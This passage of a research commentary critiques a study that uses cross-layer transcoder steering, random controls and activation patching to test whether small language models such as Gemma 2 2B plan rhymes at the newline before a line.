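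The July revision also corrected an error in the code that detected active features. A transcoder's encoder reads the residual stream before the MLP adds its output, but the code had read the stream afterwards. After the correction, three rhyme features that had seemed active at the last token of the Gemma prompt, with activations of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36, had activations of exactly zero. *Planning or Improvisation?* reports a test at layer 25 that confirmed the correction. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output had a cosine similarity of 0.945 with the true output when the encoder read the stream before the MLP, but was worse than predicting zero when it read the stream afterwards.

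This error didn't affect the steering results, which depend only on the features' decoder vectors, but it changes what the results mean. These features were inactive in Gemma at the position where steering worked. Suppressing an inactive feature only adds its direction with a minus sign, so both halves of the intervention added something to Gemma's activations instead of removing something already there.

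Two broader claims in the April paper also need qualifying. The first is that only cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can reveal planning, because six methods other than this form of CLT feature injection failed to redirect Gemma's rhymes. However, Jacopin judged those six methods by whether the target word became the model's top prediction, and the successful one by how much the word's probability rose. Maar and colleagues also redirected rhymes in many open models without any transcoder.

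The other claim, the "prolepsis" of the title, was that models commit to an answer early and no later layer corrects it. To test this, Jacopin injected "around" in layers 22 to 25 of Gemma and then a competing feature for "back" in layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength. The probability of "around" rose slightly, from 0.457 to 0.509, and "back" stayed negligible. But the "commitment" was itself injected, and that injection continued in the same layers as the attempted correction. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether Gemma can revise a choice of its own. In another test, the model rhymed in none of ten couplets when layers 22 to 25 were skipped, but the intact model had rhymed in only two of ten, so the difference could easily be chance.

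Despite the correction, the documentation for *candle-mi*, the software library used for these experiments, still describes the position sweep as a reproduction, on a consumer graphics card, of Anthropic's planning result.

### Three claims instead of one

*Planning or Improvisation?* splits the Claude result into three claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Steering towards a different word works at only one position.
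2. That position is the newline before the line.
3. The model represents the planned word at the newline before it writes the line.

A model that improvises could satisfy the first claim, as the April experiment showed. Only the second and third are evidence of planning.

The new study covers six public CLTs and four base models: Qwen-3 0.6B, Qwen-3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Gemma, the largest, has 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin used a program to find features, rather than attribution graphs. The program compared every feature's decoder vector with the vectors for all tokens in the model's vocabulary, kept features that pointed to an ordinary English word, and grouped them by rhyme using a pronouncing dictionary. In the smaller Gemma CLT, 287 of about 426,000 features passed this filter.

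The main experiment used seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme family. For each one, Jacopin steered at every token position in a poem that stopped just before the rhyme word, using eight strengths from 0.5 to 100. The table shows the best result for each combination.

| Model | CLT features | Prompt's rhyme | Probability of injected word, unsteered | Best probability, steered | Ratio | Best strength |
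|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | -out | $4.8 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.482 | 9,974,880 | 25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | -ee | $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.853 | 806,260 | 25 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 16,000 per layer | -ation | $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.009 | 33,860 | 25 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | $2.9 \times 10^{-8}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 157 | 1 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 16.4 | 5 |
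| Qwen-3 0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 5.4 | 10 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $8.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3.8 | 2.5 |

In all seven, steering worked at only one position, which was the last token of the prompt in six and the token before it in the other. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 earlier sweeps, each for one prompt and one injected word. In 247 of them, some position rose to more than ten times the sweep's background level, and it was always the last position.

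But the injected word became likely enough to change what the model writes only in the Gemma and Llama combinations. The ratios don't show this. In the fourth row of the table, steering multiplied the word's probability by 157, but the word started at 3 in 100 million, so the model would still almost never write it. If the word had started at 1%, multiplying its odds by 157 would have raised its probability to about 61%, and the model would usually write it. A steering result therefore needs to include the probabilities as well as the ratio.

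### Random features and dead salmon

A reviewer objected that these sweeps might only show where an injection has the most direct route to the output. Jacopin tested this for each of the three strongest combinations by replacing the injected feature with ten random features from the same layer, and then with ten random directions of the same length. In 25 of the 30 random-feature draws, the feature raised the probability of its top word most at the last token. The other five draws produced no spike.

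So we can learn almost nothing about rhyming from the position of the spike, but its size is more informative. The highest probability any random feature gave to its own word was about 0.000004 in Gemma and 0.003 in Llama, compared with 0.48 and 0.85 for the real features. In the Qwen-3 combination, the real feature did only four times better than the best random one, which isn't enough to show that the effect depended on that particular feature.

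The reviewer's objection is strongest for features that write in the last layer, because no attention follows and they can only affect the next token. But a Gemma feature that reads at layer 16 also had its largest effect at the last token, even though the nine attention layers after it could have carried its effect forward from earlier tokens.

Another control tests whether the procedure would find an effect in a network that has learned nothing. The idea goes back to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis reported brain regions that predicted the people's emotions, because it had made many comparisons without correcting for them. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability research has similar problems. They recommend running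 the same method on $B$ randomised versions of the network and calculating

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the real one}}{B+1}.$$

Their own example shows why beating chance isn't enough. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of the language model BERT to separate positive from negative film reviews. The classifiers scored well above chance at every layer, but those trained on 100 randomised versions of BERT did so well that no layer of the real model was significantly better.

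Jacopin ran the steering procedure on three versions of Gemma with random weights and three with the trained weights shuffled. The largest ratio was 3.5 with random weights and 99 with shuffled weights, compared with almost 10 million in the trained model. With six randomised networks, the formula's smallest possible $p$ is 1/7, or about 0.14, so this control can't reach the usual 5% threshold. That limit matters little for Gemma, because the trained model's ratio is five orders of magnitude larger than any of the controls'.

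Three of the Qwen-3 ratios in the table are below the 99 that a shuffled Gemma produced. This compares different models, but Jacopin ran no random controls on those three combinations, and each ratio is the best of at least 160 settings of position and strength. The evidence for a single effective position is therefore strong in two combinations and much weaker in the others.

Comparing a model with randomised networks also can't show whether it plans or improvises, because a model has to learn to do either. Méloux and colleagues list a separate type of error, which is to measure one quantity and make a claim about another. The April paper is a good example, since it measured where a push had the most effect but reported the result as where the model plans.

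### Letting the model write the whole line

In all of these sweeps, the prompt ended one word before the rhyme, so the model had nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the poems after the third line and had the models write the whole fourth line, as in the Claude experiment. The newline was now both the last token of the prompt and the place where Anthropic had reported planning. Four combinations, this time including the 2.5-million-feature CLT for Gemma, produced 8,640 lines, a quarter of them without steering.

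With the smaller Gemma CLT, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, and it was never the first word without steering. The rest of the line continued normally. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with the prompt's "about".

Across the four combinations, the injected word appeared in 1,545 steered lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them. The intervention put the word first in 470 of 540 Llama lines and 366 of 720 lines with the larger Gemma CLT, but in only one of 180 Qwen-3 lines. The Qwen-3 result is of little use, because an injection that fails to affect even the next word can't be expected to affect the rhyme.

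In the Gemma and Llama tests, steering barely changed the rhyme. With the smaller Gemma CLT, the number of lines ending in the same rhyme family as "around" rose from 21 to 38 of 720, but some of these ended in "around", the injected word. After Jacopin excluded lines ending in that word, the counts were 17 without steering and 23 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Planning or Improvisation?* also gives a stricter count of rhymes, which excludes every line containing "around" and falls from 17 without steering to 0 with it. The paper infers that steering removes rhymes the model would have produced on its own. This doesn't follow, because 703 of the 720 steered lines contain "around". That left only 17 lines to count, and at the unsteered rate fewer than one of them would be expected to have the rhyme. The milder count is a better measure, and it shows no clear change.

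These numbers are large enough to rule out an effect anywhere near the 70% success rate in Claude. The smallest effects the test could have detected ranged from 1.3% of lines with the larger Gemma CLT to 6.1% with the smaller one. An earlier version of the test used one poem and 20 lines per condition, too few to distinguish no effect from one as large as 40%. Jacopin reran the test after reviewers asked about its statistical power, and only then noticed that the injected word was turning up at the start of the line.

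The test's weak point is its choice of features. Choosing features by their decoder vectors selects those that amount to "say this word next". Injecting one at the newline should make the word come next, whether or not the model also stores a plan there. Anthropic's graphs had instead led to ordinary features for words such as "green". The 703 lines show only that the injected features have a strong but brief effect. A feature like Anthropic's might influence the end of a line in Gemma too.

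### Looking for a plan at the newline

The third claim requires features for the coming rhyme to be active at the newline. Jacopin measured the share of all active features whose decoder vectors pointed to the rhyme, both at the newline and at ordinary tokens in the middle of a line. If the model stored a plan at the newline, the share should have been higher there.

In Gemma the share was 0% at the newlines and 0.28% at the ordinary tokens, and in Llama it was 1.02% and 2.06%. The paper's text says the share was never higher at the newline than at ordinary tokens, but its figures show that it was slightly higher in three of the five Qwen-3 combinations. The largest difference was 0.76% against 0.69%. Differences this small don't suggest a plan. Still, the count used only one poem per combination and would miss any feature that represents a word without directly promoting it.

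Activation patching doesn't require choosing features. Jacopin wrote pairs of prompts for Gemma 2 2B that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme. Jacopin then replaced the whole residual stream at the newline in one prompt with that from the other, at every layer, and had Gemma generate the fourth line. Because the prompts differed only in that last word, the patch could transfer little else.

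With patching, only 11 of 1,260 lines took the other prompt's rhyme, compared with 4 without it, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Patching one layer at a time gave 10 such lines. Gemma produced the rhyme that its own prompt called for in only about 30% of lines, so even if the newline had controlled the rhyme completely, the patch should have redirected only roughly 370 lines.

Gemma's newline state did carry some information about how the previous line ended. The two newline states weren't identical (their cosine similarity was 0.925), and patching raised the number of cases where the line began with the other prompt's rhyme word from 4 to 33. But Gemma apparently doesn't use this information to choose the rhyme.

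Jacopin checked the procedure in three ways. Replacing a newline state with itself changed nothing. Replacing it with the state from a line ending in the same rhyme did not significantly change the rhymes. Patching a token earlier in the line, where the two prompts are still identical, left every count unchanged. This last check had exposed a bug in an earlier version of the code.

All three are cases where nothing should happen. The test lacks a positive control, such as patching the last word of the third line, which redirected the rhyme in most of the models in *Where's the Plan?*. If that patch also redirected the rhyme on Jacopin's prompts, the failure at the newline would be more convincing. The result still agrees with what *Where's the Plan?* found, that only Gemma 3 27B depended strongly on the newline.

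Jacopin could run the patching test on only one model. The test requires poems whose third line starts a new rhyme, and Llama 3.2 1B rhymed on at most 8% of those, too few to detect a change.

### How much depends on the experimenter's choices

Some of the researcher's decisions in the steering experiments mattered more in this study than the choice of model. The best steering strength ranged from 1 to 25. In one Qwen-3 combination, the effect shrank steadily as the strength increased, so using 25 throughout, which would suit Gemma and Llama, would have led a researcher to underestimate it.

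The choice of injected feature had an even larger effect. In the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 with the 16,000-feature CLT, Jacopin first used the feature that best represented the target's rhyme group, which raised the target's probability by a factor of 3.5. The feature closest to the target word itself raised it by a factor of 33,860. Features for specific words were not always better, since the rhyme-group feature did three times better with a different rhyme family.

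A small detail in how a program ranks features can reverse a test's conclusion. In a comparison of transcoder types on Llama, CLT features at first seemed unable to steer the model. They changed the target's probability by less than one in a million, while per-layer features raised it by 0.99. The program had ranked each CLT feature by what it wrote to its own layer. When Jacopin instead ranked the features by their strongest effect on any later layer, which fits how a CLT is supposed to work, they raised the probability by about 0.9.

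How much suppressing the original rhyme group contributed also varied unpredictably. Injecting the new feature without suppression kept 96% of the effect in one Qwen-3 combination and about 7% in another.

*Planning or Improvisation?* concludes from the differences between combinations that the size of the effect depends on the transcoder, not the model. The evidence for this is weak because the CLTs for Gemma and Llama came from one developer, those for Qwen-3 came from another, and no model was tested with CLTs from both. Two CLTs for Qwen-3 0.6B gave very different results, but most of that gap comes from a different choice of feature. A fairer conclusion is that nobody can yet compare planning across models by the strength of CLT steering.

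### The attribution graphs that were possible after all

*Planning or Improvisation?* says it relies on decoder vectors because no tools exist for building attribution graphs with these CLTs on consumer hardware. This appears to be wrong. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, circuit-tracer added support for CLTs in its August 2025 release, a year before the stress test. The circuit-tracer documentation lists both Gemma CLTs and the Llama CLT that Jacopin used.

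The Qwen-3 CLTs also work with it. BluelightAI's *Circuit Tracing with the Qwen3 Cross-Layer Transcoders* describes a graph for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on a prompt about the US president in 2010, with a notebook that anyone can open in Google Colab. The graph linked features for "president", years around 2010 and political figures to the answer "Barack". When the company removed the year features, the model named presidents from other decades.

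Memory could still be an obstacle. According to *circuit-tracer*'s documentation, Gemma 2 2B runs on Colab's 15-gigabyte chips, which have slightly less memory than the 16 gigabytes Jacopin had. The documentation doesn't specify whether this includes the larger CLT. But the library can move data off the chip when memory runs short, and Jacopin had already used it to check that the new software computed the same feature activations. So Jacopin could probably have run at least the smaller Gemma CLT.

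The study's main weakness is its lack of attribution graphs. A graph can reveal a feature at the newline that represents "rabbit" without directly promoting that word, which Jacopin's method can't do. A much closer test of the Claude result on the same models would be to build graphs for the rhymes Gemma completes successfully, then steer with whatever features they show at the newline.

### Three explanations

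Jacopin considers three reasons why the newline has so little effect in these models. The first is scale, since Claude is probably far larger than any of them. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning in Qwen-3 increases with model size. The newline effect in Gemma 3 27B is also consistent with this explanation, though the 70-billion-parameter Llama lacks the effect.

A second possibility is that the models do store a plan at the newline, but in a form the CLTs don't capture. This is a serious objection to the steering results and the feature counts, but the patching test largely answers it for Gemma 2 2B because it replaced everything at the newline, including anything a CLT would miss. The study has no such evidence for Llama or Qwen-3, although *Where's the Plan?* also found almost no newline effect when patching small models from those families.

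The remaining explanation is that small models improvise, choosing the rhyme only when they reach it. Nainani and colleagues concluded this about the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the carrot couplet, using different features and a different method. Improvisation is compatible with the first explanation, since small models may improvise while larger ones plan. Jacopin's earlier draft presented improvisation as a finding. The current version says only that the newline plan was "not recovered", after reviewers objected that failing to find a plan doesn't prove there isn't one.

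That caution is justified, partly because the evidence is narrow. One person chose the poems, wrote most of the software and analysed the results, and the longest test used four poems for Gemma, three for Llama and one for Qwen-3. But Jacopin set the main criteria for success before running the experiments and published the code and the generated lines, so others can check the counts or repeat the experiments with more poems.

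Small models might also plan over a short range, retrieving the rhyme only a few words before the end of the line. None of the newline tests would detect this. A researcher could test for it by putting the same half-written fourth line after both versions of the third, then patching that line's words one at a time to see how far before the rhyme the model starts to depend on them.
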